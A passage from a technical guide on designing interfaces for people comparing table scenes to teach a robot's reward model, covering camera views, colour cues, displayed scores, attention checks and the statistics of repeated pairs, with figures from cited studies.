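If no single view shows everything, the interface can show several. *DreamEdit3D* (2026), a study of software that edits three-dimensional objects, showed people an original object and two edited versions. Each appeared in four pictures, from the front, right, back and left, for a total of 12 per comparison. People could answer "cannot decide" and had no time limit.

Everyone sees the same pictures this way, and nobody has to learn to steer a camera. But people have more to look at, since four views of two tables make eight pictures. The owner also has to work out that the mug in one picture is the same mug as in another. Putting matching views next to each other helps, with A from above beside B from above.

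Distances between objects are easiest to judge from above, so four views from around the sides would be a poor choice for a table. An overhead view, an angled view from the front, and a view from behind the screen should be enough for the mug and laptop.

### A free camera

A free camera lets the owner check whatever seems doubtful. *SpaceFlow* (2026), another study of generated objects, let people turn both candidates to any angle before choosing one or answering "No difference". It did not test whether turning them improved the answers.

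In *The Psychophysics of Human Three-Dimensional Active Visuospatial Problem-Solving*, Solbach and Tsotsos (2023) measured how people compare real objects when they can move freely. They mounted two 3D-printed block shapes on posts and asked 47 participants whether the shapes were the same or different, with no third answer and no time limit. Participants could walk around in an area of about 3.4 by 4.3 metres but couldn't touch the objects. Special glasses and motion trackers recorded where they looked and how they moved.

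Over 846 trials, people were right about 94% of the time, and 91% of the time even with the most complex shapes. But the average trial took 47.5 seconds, 92 eye fixations and 16.6 metres of head movement. At that pace, 100 comparisons would take 79 minutes.

Solbach and Tsotsos had no group that stood still, so their experiment doesn't show how much the movement improved accuracy. Their question also had a correct answer, and turning a scene with a mouse takes less effort than walking around it. Still, several of their results are useful to someone designing a free camera:

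- People took longer when the two objects were the same. One difference is enough to show that two things aren't identical, but ruling out all differences means checking everything.
- They also took longer when the objects faced different ways.
- Wrong answers came with more movement and more fixations than right ones, so a lot of camera movement probably indicates a difficult pair, not a reliable answer.
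- The median time fell from about 47 seconds on the first trial to 29 seconds by the fifth and sixth, while accuracy stayed the same. A few practice pairs should therefore save time later.

Participants in Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' study could also move the camera, but at five or six seconds per pair they had little time to rotate both scenes. They may have relied mostly on the starting view. If so, an interface still needs a good default view even when people can move the camera.

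A sensible interface opens each pair in a good default view, offers buttons for "from above" and "from behind", and lets the owner drag the scene if these views aren't enough. Most pairs then take no longer to compare than still images do.

### Camera controls

The two cameras should be linked, so that when the owner turns A, B turns with it. This halves the turning the owner has to do and keeps the two tables facing the same way, which made comparison faster for Solbach and Tsotsos's participants. It also stops the owner from viewing A from the front and B from behind, and mistaking the difference in angle for a difference in the mug's position. Separate cameras make sense when the scenes have different layouts, since a good position in one room may be behind a wall in the other. This is rare for tables, so an "unlink" button is enough.

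The interface can also show one state at a time. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues did this in a study, an early version of which appeared as *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), and their screen indicated which state people were looking at. If the camera doesn't move during the switch, a moved mug seems to jump and is easy to spot. But the switch has to be instant. Ronald Rensink and colleagues showed in 1997 that a brief blank between two versions of a photograph can make people miss large changes. The owner also has to remember one table while looking at the other, which takes more effort than glancing between two tables shown side by side.

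People who aren't used to 3D software soon end up looking at the underside of the table. A reset button lets them return to the default view in one click instead of guessing how to get back. The system should also return to the default view for each new pair, unless the owner chooses to keep their own.

**Hiding objects.** If the owner can click on the laptop to hide it, they can see the mug behind it without moving the camera. This takes a click or two per object, plus another to bring it back. But they may forget the laptop and judge the table as if it weren't there. Making the laptop transparent is safer than hiding it. Either way, the interface should apply the change to both states and enable the answer buttons only after the laptop is restored.

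Builders can also leave an object out from the start. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* left out a laptop to avoid clutter, since it had nothing to do with the two features people were judging. This works for questions about a single feature, but not for "which do you prefer?", because the builder can't know in advance that an object is irrelevant.

**Logging the view.** With a free camera, two people who answer the same query may have seen different views. For each state, the system should record the camera's position, direction and zoom when the person answers, along with any hidden objects. It should also keep earlier views, because the owner may have looked behind the screen and then turned back. Logging takes no effort from the owner, and the files are small.

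The system can work out from the log whether the mug was ever visible. If it wasn't, an "equal" answer should count as a skip. If it was, the log still can't prove that the owner noticed it.

### A worked example: SceneSmith

The most complete recent design comes from *SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that generates furnished rooms from a written description, for use in robot simulations. The study tested whether people preferred its rooms to those from other systems, and didn't teach a learner anything. Of 210 people recruited, 205 provided complete data, and each compared 15 pairs.

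Two rooms appear side by side below the description. In the main mode, people can orbit, pan and zoom in each room independently. They can click on an object to highlight it, then use buttons to hide it or move the camera close to it. Other buttons bring back all hidden objects, reset the view or fill the screen.

People who have slow devices or prefer still pictures can switch to clicking through nine camera angles or viewing all nine in a grid. To help the room load, the system also compresses the 3D files and fetches them only when needed. A short tutorial explains the controls. Twelve testers tried the interface and suggested changes before the study began.

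Participants answer two questions about each pair. One, "Which scene looks more realistic?", has only two answers. The other, about which scene better follows the description, also has an "Equal" button. Anyone who presses it sees a confirmation message with two options, "Let me reconsider" and "Yes, both are equal".

Participants rarely chose "Equal" when comparing a SceneSmith room with one from another system. The published counts imply 33 ties in 1,350 comparisons, or 2.4%. This low rate is weak evidence about the message's effect, because SceneSmith won more than 90% of these comparisons and few of them can have been close. When the other room came from a modified version of SceneSmith, the two rooms were much more alike, and the confidence intervals imply that roughly one answer in five was a tie. People evidently do confirm "Equal" when they mean it, but the study had no group that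 never saw the message, so we can't tell how many ties it prevented.

Copying the message into an interface for teaching a robot would make "equal" take two clicks while A and B take one, so a tired owner may pick a side just to avoid the extra click. This was acceptable for Pfaff and colleagues because they left ties out of their win rates anyway. A learner that uses ties as evidence would get guesses in place of some of them. A better design would show the message only when, judging by the log, the owner seems never to have seen one of the objects that differ, and would offer another view along with it.

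The study also gives an idea of how long thorough inspection takes. Participants took 32 minutes on average, or just over two minutes per pair, including the introduction and both questions. At that pace, an owner would need about three and a half hours to give 100 answers. A table with three objects should go much faster, since the SceneSmith rooms contained 71 on average.

### When the owner sees more than the robot

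A better view can create a new problem, because the owner may base an answer on something missing from the learner's list of numbers. Suppose the list gives each mug's position but not how full it is. An owner looking into the mugs from above can see which ones are full.

Suppose a full mug beside the laptop lowers the owner's reward by 4 units, an empty one doesn't change it, and half of the pairs show full mugs. In a forced choice between a mug beside the laptop and one far away, the owner picks the distant mug 98% of the time if the mugs are full and 50% of the time if they are empty. The learner can't distinguish these cases, so its data combine them into an average of 74%. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this to a penalty of about 1.05, which is far too low for full mugs and too high for empty ones. It is also below the true average of 2, because the answers about full mugs are already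 so one-sided that a stronger preference would barely change them.

More answers won't help. The builder has to add fullness to the learner's input, or stop varying it.

The learner can also receive information that people don't see. In the study that left the laptop out of the picture, the learner still received its position. If the laptop happened to be on the left in most of the states people chose, the learner could infer that they preferred it there, although nobody had seen it. An object removed from the picture should usually be removed from the learner's input as well.

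A second gap between training and use is that the robot has less information at home. A simulator provides the mug's exact position, so a learned reward function can give a low score to a mug behind the screen. At home, the robot has only its own cameras. If they can't see behind the screen either, the robot can't act on the preference it learned, even though that preference is right.

In *Vision in Action* (2025), a person wearing a virtual reality headset steers a two-armed robot to give demonstrations. This setup addresses *observation mismatch*, the paper's term for the difference between what the person sees and what the robot learns from. The person sees what the robot sees, so they look around as the robot will have to.

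The type of teaching matters as well. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) had people play a teaching game in which teacher and learner didn't always perceive the same things. This mismatch hurt explanations in words more than demonstrations, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuances. They didn't test comparisons, but the result is a reason for caution about written comments from an owner who can see more than the robot.

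Showing the owner only the robot's view would bring back the blind spots that the free camera was meant to remove. Which view to use depends on what the learner receives:

- **Exact positions from a simulator.** Let the owner look from anywhere, provided everything they can see and care about is in the learner's input.
- **Pictures from the robot's cameras.** Show those pictures first, with a button for a free view. If the free view changes the owner's answer, the robot is missing something important, and the builder should add a camera or teach the robot to look behind the screen before it puts a mug down.

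## Colouring the objects that matter, and other cues

People can overlook an object in plain view. An owner who doesn't notice that the mug has moved will judge by the plate, or press "equal" if nothing else has changed.

A *salience cue* draws attention to part of a picture, for example by colouring the mug bright blue. This helps the owner find the difference faster. But the owner may also take the colour as a hint about what they should care about, or spend so long looking at the mug that they miss something else.

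### The blue mug, twice

If the mug's safe position adds 3 to snapshot A's reward and the racked plate adds 2 to snapshot B's, A is better by 1, so an attentive owner picks it 73% of the time. An owner who overlooks the mug compares only the plates and picks A 12% of the time.

In snapshot C, the laptop sticks out over the edge of the table and the mug is on its tray. In snapshot D, the laptop is safe, and the mug is off its tray but nowhere near the laptop. This owner cares mostly about the laptop, so its safety adds 3 to D's reward, while having the mug on its tray adds 1 to C's. D is better by 2. An attentive owner picks it 88% of the time, but one who overlooks the laptop picks it 27% of the time.

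The table shows what a Bradley-Terry learner would estimate after many answers to each pair. It assumes that blue paint cuts the share of answers in which the owner overlooks the mug from 30% to 10%, and raises the share in which they overlook the laptop from 10% to 30%. These shares are invented, since nobody has measured them.

| Pair | True advantage | Estimate with plain objects | Estimate with a blue mug |
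|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, where the mug matters most | 1 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| D over C, where the laptop matters most | 2 | 1.51 | 0.83 |

The same paint repairs one estimate and damages the other, and the answers alone don't show which has happened.

The risk depends on the question. If the question is "In which picture is the mug further from the laptop?", the builder has already decided what the answer is about, and colouring both objects just helps the owner find them. If the question is "Which do you prefer?", the builder is guessing what the owner values when choosing which objects to colour, and that guess can end up in the data.

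Some colours also suggest that something is good or bad. *How are your robot friends doing?* (2020), a design study of displays for people who steer robots remotely, used green for positive robot states, red for negative ones and yellow for those in between. Most people know this code from traffic lights, so a mug coloured red looks like a warning before the owner has thought about where the mug is.

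### What vision research suggests

Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade showed in 1980 that people find an object with a unique colour about equally fast however many other objects surround it. When the target differs only in a combination of features, such as being the one red circle among red squares and blue circles, each extra object adds time. People should therefore notice a blue mug among grey objects almost at once. Colour probably saves more time in a cluttered scene, such as the furnished rooms in the study by Pfaff and colleagues, than on a table with three objects, where the search is short anyway.

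This advantage shrinks as the builder colours more objects. John Duncan and Glyn Humphreys found in 1989 that search slows down when the objects around the target look more like it and less like each other. Six objects in six bright colours are close to the worst case for finding any one of them.

Telling the owner to ignore the paint may not work. In experiments Jan Theeuwes published in 1992, people looking for an object with a unique shape were slower when another object had a different colour, even though colour never mattered to the task.

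Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and Jacob Seagull (1999) studied the closest parallel to the laptop at the table's edge. Their participants searched for targets hidden in terrain while cues on a display pointed to some of the targets. The cues helped people find expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones.

All of these tasks had a correct answer. They show where people look, but not how much people care about what they see.

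### Highlighted features in robot clips

No published experiment appears to compare coloured with plain objects in state comparisons. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues did not include a plain version. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), the most thorough related study, used clips of a robot arm, with charts and marked moments in the video as cues rather than coloured objects.

The researchers first watched how people compare clips without help. Twelve people, most of them unfamiliar with robotics, compared 36 pairs of clips in which a robot arm picked up one of six cans and put it in a bin. The screen followed the design by Christiano and colleagues. Afterwards the participants watched a recording of their session and explained what they had been thinking.

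One participant hadn't noticed a can bumping into the table. Another treated knocking a can over as a serious fault because he assumed the robot couldn't pick it up afterwards. When he saw the robot push a can over and still grab it, he changed how much weight he gave to collisions, so his early and late answers followed different standards. Others didn't know how long movements usually were, so they couldn't tell whether a particular one was long. Some features people said they would care about, such as the force of a contact, aren't visible in a video. Several people found the work boring, and many kept asking how many pairs were left.

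The system that Lyu and colleagues then built adds four things to the conventional pair of clips:

- **Marked moments.** Buttons lead to events such as a collision or the can's highest point. Hovering over a button shows a still picture, and clicking it replays that moment in a loop, in both clips if they share it.
- **Charts of unusual features.** For each clip, the system finds the feature that lies furthest from its average, measured in standard deviations. A chart shows how that feature varies across all clips, with lines for the two on screen.
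- **A planned order.** People first see pairs that differ a lot, to learn what the robot can do, and harder pairs later.
- **Messages.** The system repeats an earlier pair about once every ten pairs. It praises people who give the same answer again and suggests a break to those who don't.

In the main study, 42 people each labelled 105 different pairs and 10 repeated ones. Half used the new system, and the other half saw only the two clips and a progress bar. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

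| Measure | Conventional screen | FARPLS | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs answered the same way | 79% | 89% | Yes |
| Time for all pairs | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds | Yes |
| Mental effort | 3.28 | 3.00 | No |
| Confidence in own answers | 4.81 | 5.29 | No |
| Ease of settling on criteria | 4.67 | 5.62 | Yes |
| Help with identifying important features | 4.10 | 5.76 | Yes |
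| Feeling of possibly overlooking details | 4.00 | 3.90 | No |
| Boredom | 4.95 | 4.19 | Yes |

The new screen took 39% more time, or about 16 seconds per pair instead of 12, but people didn't find it more tiring.

In interviews, the researchers asked the 21 people who used the conventional screen which of 11 features they had noticed. Nobody had missed collisions, but 18 had neglected power use, 14 contact force, 8 the orientation of the can relative to the gripper, and 7 the speed. People who used FARPLS reported noticing all 11, as expected, because the system had presented them. For power use and contact force, it supplied information that the clips don't contain. Orientation and speed are better examples of what a cue can do, because people often missed them even though they were visible in the clips.

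Both groups gave middling answers when asked whether they might have overlooked something. People can't report what they failed to notice, so a builder can't use such answers to find out whether an interface needs cues.

### How much of this came from the highlighting?

The study can't show whether highlighting raised consistency, because the two groups differed in more than the highlighting. The messages alone could have raised it. They appeared right after each repeated pair and told people whether the system had classed them as paying attention, which gave them a good reason to take more care over the next pair.

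The order of the pairs may have mattered too. Each person saw only 105 of the 435 possible pairs. The conventional screen drew them at random, while FARPLS started with pairs of very different clips, so its first repeated pairs were probably easier to judge the same way twice. Lyu and colleagues say future work should test the parts of their ordering method separately.

Consistency can also mislead as a measure of how well a cue works, because FARPLS highlights the same unusual features when a pair comes up again. Someone who chose by power use because of the chart will see the same chart and probably choose by power use again, whether or not they care about it. A cue can therefore raise consistency by helping people apply their own standards, or by leading everyone to use the same standard even if it isn't theirs. An independent measure of what the participants wanted could distinguish these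 two effects, but the study had none, and the researchers didn't have enough data to train and test a reward model on the answers.

Participants did not find the extra information distracting (2.76 out of 7) or overwhelming (3.10). They disagreed more about whether it kept them from observing other details in the videos. The average rating was 3.86, near the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 2.13, so a fair number of people must have felt that it did.

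The rule for choosing what to highlight would also need care on a table, because it picks whatever is most unusual compared with the pool, and the owner may not care about that. Suppose mugs in the pool stand 35 centimetres from the laptop on average, with a standard deviation of 10, while racked plates stand upright on average, with a standard deviation of about one degree. If a snapshot shows a mug at 20 centimetres and a plate leaning by 3 degrees, the mug is 1.5 standard deviations from its average and the plate is about 3, so the rule highlights the plate. Some participants wanted to choose the features themselves, but Lyu and colleagues point out that people may not know which features matter to them, especially at the start.

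### Faded text

In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied people comparing two responses from a language model, and could check their choices against a reference. Their interface splits each response into short claims, fades the claims less relevant to the user's question, and draws links between similar claims in the two responses.

In an online study with 160 people, accuracy was 4.7% higher than with plain text, and 6.4% higher when people were unsure of their answer. Accuracy here means agreement with the choices in an existing set of human comparisons. Each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average. The study tested the redesign as a whole, so it is unclear how much the fading contributed to the gain. A smaller study with 36 people looked at two parts separately. Ranking the claims helped people focus on key information, and linking them made comparing easier.

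Linking should help with table scenes too. If the mug has the same colour in both pictures, the owner can match it between them immediately, even after the camera has turned.

Shi and colleagues warn that their design isn't well suited to judging a text as a whole, such as its tone. A similar limit probably applies to tables. An owner who wants the table to look inviting is judging all the objects together, and a bright blue mug spoils the look they are judging.

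### A score above each clip

A number that rates each option is a stronger cue. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) used one in *Residual Reward Models*, which tested a learner that starts from a rough, ready-made reward function and corrects it with people's comparisons. Five volunteers compared clips of a simulated robot arm that had to open a window, with 400 queries in a training run. Each clip was labelled above with its total reward, which was apparently calculated with the simulator's own reward function.

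The volunteers chose with the left and right arrow keys. The space bar recorded a tie, but Cao and colleagues asked them to avoid it, and offered the score to help volunteers who couldn't decide.

In the kind of comparison the researchers illustrate, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower score. A movement can earn a high reward and still look clumsy or indirect. The volunteers' preference shows that people sometimes overrule a displayed score, but not how often the score swayed them, because Cao and colleagues give no count and every volunteer saw the scores. A score is also easiest to ignore when a movement is visibly clumsy. It should influence people most when they have no clear opinion, and those are the pairs for which the volunteers were allowed to use it.

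Evidence from another field suggests that the influence can be large. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) secretly gave randomly chosen comments on a news website one positive vote. These comments ended up rated about 25% higher on average than comments the researchers had left alone.

For an owner who teaches a robot, nobody has the true reward function, so the only score available to display is the learner's own estimate. That creates a loop. Suppose the owner goes along with the displayed score on 30% of pairs and answers the rest according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The owner finds table B better by 0.4, but after a few unlucky answers the learner has A ahead. Without the score, the owner would choose A 40% of the time. With it, the figure is

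0.3 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 58%

and the learner concludes that A is ahead by about 0.33. Its mistake has produced the evidence that confirms it. Under these assumptions, the learner can hold on to a wrong order whenever the true difference is below about 0.92, and asking the same question again only makes it more certain.

Showing a score also makes agreement between annotators less informative. Five independent choices of A are fairly strong evidence for A, but if all five annotators saw that A had the higher score, some may have just followed the score.

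Builders should therefore leave scores off the screen. Asking people to avoid ties makes the problem worse, because they then copy the score when they would otherwise have answered "equal". Several participants in the study by Lyu and colleagues said that seeing the robot improve would make the work more rewarding. The interface can show them a new clip of the robot between batches instead of putting a number beside the tables they are judging.

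### Asking what made the difference

The builder can ask people which objects to colour instead of guessing. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), people who had chosen between two movements of a simulated car also picked which of seven features, such as speed or the distance to other cars, was most responsible for their preference.

The answer gives the learner information that the choice alone can't provide. Suppose one snapshot has the plate in the rack and the mug far from the laptop, and the other has neither. Every sensible owner picks the tidy, safe table, so the learner gains almost nothing from the choice, but it can still learn from the reason.

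The researchers assumed that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward, with some random error. A simple version makes the chance of naming a feature proportional to exp(|c|), where c is that feature's contribution. If the mug's distance contributes 3 and the plate 1, the owner names the distance 88% of the time. If the contributions are swapped, the owner names the distance 12% of the time. A learner that considers both cases equally likely gains about 0.47 bits from the stated reason and nothing from the choice.

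In one study, 10 students who could drive each answered 20 questions with the extra feature question and 20 without it. They then compared the driving the car had learned from each set in 10 new situations, and chose the driving learned from the extended questions 74% of the time. They also agreed strongly (6.3 out of 7) that naming features had made them better at comparing.

That impression may be partly wrong. In a pilot study, people chose much more reliably when they were also asked the feature question. The researchers estimate that, at a reward difference of 0.5, people would pick the better movement 94% of the time with the feature question and 69% of the time without it. But the method also picked pairs that differed in only a few features, so that people could name one easily. The researchers note that such pairs may simply be easier to compare.

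People don't always know why they chose an option, so the interface in the study let them skip the feature question. In simulations with 40 questions, the probability that the learner assigned to reward functions close to the true one rose from 0.6 to 0.8 when uncertain users could skip. It fell to 0.23 when the learner also tried to predict which questions users would skip and avoided asking them. The researchers suspect that volume removal, their method for choosing questions, works badly with such predictions. A builder can offer an "I don't know" option without having the learner predict when people will use it.

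For the table, the builder could show the first 10 or 20 pairs in plain colours and ask after each one, "What made the difference?" The owner could choose "the mug", "the plate", "the laptop", "something else" or "I don't know". If the owner names the mug and the laptop most often, the builder should colour those. The "something else" option needs a text box, because the list of objects is also a cue and may leave out something the owner worries about, such as the cat.

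The method can miss the mug, because an owner who never notices it will never name it. To check for this, the builder can include a few pairs in which only the mug has moved, by a distance that should matter. If the owner answers "equal" but has a clear preference once the builder points out the mug, the mug needs a cue.

### Pairs that need no cue

Another way to make a difference easy to find is to choose pairs that differ in only one way. In *A Dual Representation Framework for Robot Learning with Human Guidance*, Zhang, Bansal and colleagues (2022) describe each situation with a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the gripper is holding the ball. They cut the robot's movements into segments wherever one of these facts changes. Then they show people two segments whose lists differ in one fact, or in as few as possible.

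The same rule works for snapshots. If the mug is beside the laptop in one picture and on its tray in the other, and everything else is identical, the owner can't mistakenly judge by the plate. The pictures show that the mug has moved but don't suggest that it is important.

The drawback is that the AI learns little about trade-offs from such pairs. The owner will say that a mug on its tray is better than a mug beside the laptop, and that a plate in the rack is better than one in the middle of the table. The AI can't tell from either answer whether to choose A or B, where the two goals conflict. Learning about trade-offs requires pairs with at least two differences, but pairs with a single difference are a good way to start, and they show the owner what can vary, as the early pairs in FARPLS did.

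For those pairs, the builder can put the same mark on everything that differs between the two pictures. In A and B, the plate and the mug would get identical outlines. This helps people find the differences faster without suggesting which matters more, so it should introduce less bias than colouring the mug alone. The outlines don't show facts that are the same in both pictures but affect the choice. If the mug is full in both A and B, its fullness would get no mark, even though that is why its position matters. The picture has to show that the mug is full in some other way, for example with a visible level of coffee or a small label.

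### Colours that everyone can tell apart

About one man in 12 and one woman in 200 of northern European descent have trouble distinguishing some reds and greens, so blue and orange are a safer pair. Designers of comparison interfaces still often use red and green together. In FARPLS, charts mark the normal range with a green band and the unusual value with a red line, and Torne and colleagues coloured one of the two states red and the goal green.

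The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for accessible websites, require that colour never be the only means of conveying information. Adding an outline, a label, or a different shape or pattern meets this requirement. A quick check is to view the interface in greyscale. If the mug no longer stands out, it needs a cue other than hue. *How are your robot friends doing?* describes a greyscale version of its display, which was expected to reduce visual noise but make robot states harder to tell apart.

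Unlike paint, outlines also leave the mug's real appearance intact for an owner who cares about it. If the robot learns from pictures instead of exact positions, the system should keep an unmarked copy of each picture for training. Otherwise the robot may learn to rely on blue outlines that won't be there in a real kitchen.

### Which cue to use

There is no direct test, but the evidence that colour helps people find an object is stronger than the evidence that it helps them judge it. When a question asks about one feature, the builder can safely colour the objects it names. For "Which do you prefer?", the better default is to put identical outlines around everything that differs between the two states, with a button to turn them off.

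Colouring only the objects that seem important makes sense once the owner's own reasons have identified them. The builder should still leave about one pair in five plain. If the owner gives the mug much more weight in the outlined pairs than in the plain ones, the outlines have changed the answers, and the builder has to find out whether the owner had been overlooking the mug or cares about it only because it was outlined. The quickest way to tell is probably to show the owner a few of the conflicting pairs again, with each difference described in words.

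## Checking the interface and the answers

An answer from an owner who studied both tables looks the same in the data as one from an owner who clicked just to get to the next pair, so the builder has to plan checks in advance to tell them apart. Most checks need only a few extra pairs, but each detects a different problem, and an owner can pass nearly all of them while answering a different question from the one on the screen.

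### One session, step by step

Suppose the owner will answer 120 pairs at about six seconds each. The numbers below are a suggestion, and no study has tested this mix.

1. The owner reads the instructions, sees an example for each button, and writes a sentence or two about what makes a table good (4 minutes).
2. They answer 10 practice pairs, including one in which they have to turn the scene to find the mug (2 minutes). The system discards these answers.
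3. They answer three blocks of 40 pairs, with a short break between blocks (15 minutes in total).
4. They go through five or six of their answers with the builder (5 minutes).

Of the 120 pairs, 88 are new, 12 are check questions whose answers the builder knows, and 20 are earlier pairs with the sides swapped. Checking takes up about a quarter of the pairs, but the learner can also use the repeat answers.

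Before the first real session, the builder should watch about five people from outside the project use the interface while they think aloud. Five people are too few to measure an error rate, but there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will run into a problem that affects one person in three.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues gave their participants 50 practice pairs about a cup and a laptop, while the main rounds were about utensils, a stove and a person. Practising on a different feature teaches people the controls without settling their opinion on the feature being tested. Before each main round, participants also wrote down how they wanted the robot to behave, so the builder can compare their answers with what they wrote.

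### Check questions

Only the owner knows their preferences, so most preference pairs can't serve as check questions. The exceptions are pairs in which one table is better in every way, such as a tidy table and the same table with coffee spilled on the laptop. Questions about one feature, such as which mug is further from the laptop, are easier to check because the simulator can compute the answer.

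The builder can also tell people what to value. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), participants compared two trajectories under a reward function the researchers had given them, so the researchers could calculate which answer was better. For the table, the instruction might be "For the next five pairs, care only about the laptop." Wrong answers then suggest a problem with the pictures, the controls or the person's attention, since the person's own taste doesn't affect which answer is right.

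In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) checked crowd workers' answers by taking four of the 12 comparisons in each set from a control task with known answers. Workers earned 50 cents per set, which took about two minutes. The researchers accepted those who completed the whole set and did no worse on the control task than one wrong answer and one "I don't know". They rejected 12 of 78 people.

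Someone who clicks left or right at random has a 31% chance of getting at most one of four questions wrong. If all 12 discarded workers were clicking at random, about five other random clickers would have passed. With 10 checks and two mistakes allowed, only about 5% of random clickers would pass, while a careful person who gets 97% of such easy questions right would almost always pass.

*DARC* (2026), a study of language-model responses, describes a protocol in which about 10% of the items are randomly placed checks. Its example exclusion rules remove anyone who fails more than two attention checks, or whose answers fall outside a set tolerance on more than 20% of the items with known answers. The builder should choose such rules before seeing any results, because it is tempting to exclude people whose answers contradict the hypothesis.

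Two identical tables are a good check on the "equal" button, but they can't be used to measure δ. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated how similar pairs of texts were, and they gave identical texts the top score 46 times out of 48. Since people sometimes miss even identical pairs, one failure is a poor reason to throw out someone's answers.

Excluding people can also shift the result in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed ratings of how harmful requests to a language model were. People whose ratings were less consistent also rated the requests as less harmful, by about 13 points out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. It is not yet known whether such filtering produces a better reward model, so a builder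 who excludes people should report the results with and without them.

None of this applies to an owner teaching their own robot, because nobody can replace them. If the owner fails the checks, the builder should suspect a problem with the interface.

### Does it matter who answers?

Balsells and colleagues also compared four sources of answers. Their method, GEAR, extends the one by Torne and colleagues to robots that nobody puts back at the starting point between attempts. People saw two states and said which was closer to a goal, or that they were unable to judge. For this comparison, the task was to find the way through four simulated rooms. The answers came from:

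- 66 crowd workers, who gave 445 labels;
- 29 people from a university mailing list, mostly experts in computer science or robotics, who gave 752;
- one non-expert, an acquaintance of the researchers, who gave 327;
- one expert who knew the project and its algorithm well, who gave 341.

The researchers conclude that GEAR can learn from non-experts without performing worse, which fits the earlier results with untrained volunteers. They also trained two real robots with answers from crowd workers. One learned to cross a living room with 453 labels from 40 people over eight hours, and the other to push an object across a surface with 200 labels from 22 people in an hour.

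But the comparison is weak evidence about how good the answers were. Like Torne and colleagues' method, GEAR uses the answers only to guide exploration, so it can succeed even when some are wrong. The 29 mostly expert annotators also gave more than twice as many labels as the single non-expert, so a difference in learning speed could have come from expertise, the number of labels or the number of people.

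The study did not repeat any pairs to check whether people answered consistently, and it reports no accuracy for any group. Accuracy would have been easy to measure, because the simulator can calculate which of two positions is closer to the goal by the shortest route around the walls. A builder who repeats this comparison should give every group the same pairs and score each answer.

### Repeated pairs

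Repeats test whether an owner gives the same answer twice. The simplest model of a forced choice assumes that the owner has a definite preference for every pair and presses the wrong button with probability e, independently each time. The two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the share of repeats that agree is

(1 − e)² + e²

If e is 10%, this is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. Conversely, if a share r of the repeats agree, then e = (1 − √(2r − 1)) / 2.

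Repeated pairs should have their sides swapped, because otherwise someone who always presses the left button would appear perfectly consistent. At least 30 or 40 other pairs should come between a pair and its repeat, so that people judge the tables again instead of remembering what they pressed.

A few repeats give only a rough estimate of one person's consistency. If an owner gives the same answer on 15 of 20 repeats, their agreement rate is 75%, with a 95% margin of error of about 19 points. The true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%, which corresponds to an error rate between 3% and 33%. Two annotators who score 65% and 85% on 20 repeats each may well be equally reliable, so the builder shouldn't rank them. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take almost 290 repeats per person.

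If the builder pools 20 repeats from each of 12 people, the 240 repeats shrink the margin of error to about 5.5 points, or somewhat more because people differ. That is enough for the builder to notice when a new version of the interface has made answers much less consistent.

The formula also assumes that every pair is equally easy, but under the Bradley-Terry model people make more errors when the difference in reward is small. If the difference is 0.4 for half the pairs and 3 for the other half, people pick the worse table 22% of the time on average. They give the same answer to a repeated pair 71% of the time, and from this the formula gives an error rate of 17%.

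*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found a pattern that fits this. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and judged some of them again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 repeats. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. With so few repeats, that gap could be chance. The formula would put the error rate at 20%, but people could also answer "about the same" the second time, so some of the other 32% of repeats may not have been reversals.

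A learner can score higher than the repeat rate, although people sometimes treat that rate as the limit. If e is 10%, only 82% of repeats agree, but a model that knew the owner's preferences perfectly would predict 90% of new answers. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences. Since 74% of the repeats agreed, the formula gives a limit of about 85%, roughly 12 percentage points above the model's score.

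A builder can check consistency without repeating questions. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) derived a ranking from each of five evaluators' choices and found that 83% to 89% of the choices matched it. These figures overstate consistency because each evaluator compared 130 texts in only 170 pairs, so few that a ranking can also fit many random choices. The researchers therefore compared the results with a chance baseline, which the evaluators beat significantly in 34 of 45 conditions. A builder with only 100 answers is better off repeating some questions.

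High agreement doesn't prove that the answers are right, either, since an owner may overlook the mug every time.

### What an "equal" button does to the repeats

With a third button, an error can produce either of two wrong answers. If both are equally likely, the share of repeats that agree is (1 − e)² + e²/2, or 81.5% at an error rate of 10%, which is close to the forced-choice figure. But this formula leaves out the third button's main effect on agreement. "Equal" answers often come from people whose preference is near the threshold, and they will sometimes press "equal" and sometimes pick a side without making a careless mistake.

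The table uses the threshold model with δ at 1.

| Advantage of the better table | Forced choice: same answer | Three buttons: same answer | Moves to or from "equal" | Switches tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 36% | 50% | 14% |
| 2 | 79% | 59% | 34% | 7% |
| 4 | 96% | 91% | 8% | 1% |

At an advantage of 2, adding the "equal" button lowers consistency from 79% to 59%, although the owner's preferences haven't changed. Switches from one table to the other also fall, from 21% to 7%. A builder who compares the two interfaces by consistency alone would wrongly conclude that the button makes people careless.

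It is better to report three numbers: the share of identical answers, the share that moved to or from "equal", and the share that switched from one table to the other. Switches are the most worrying. "I can't tell" answers should be counted separately, because an owner who couldn't see the mug the first time but found it the second hasn't been inconsistent.

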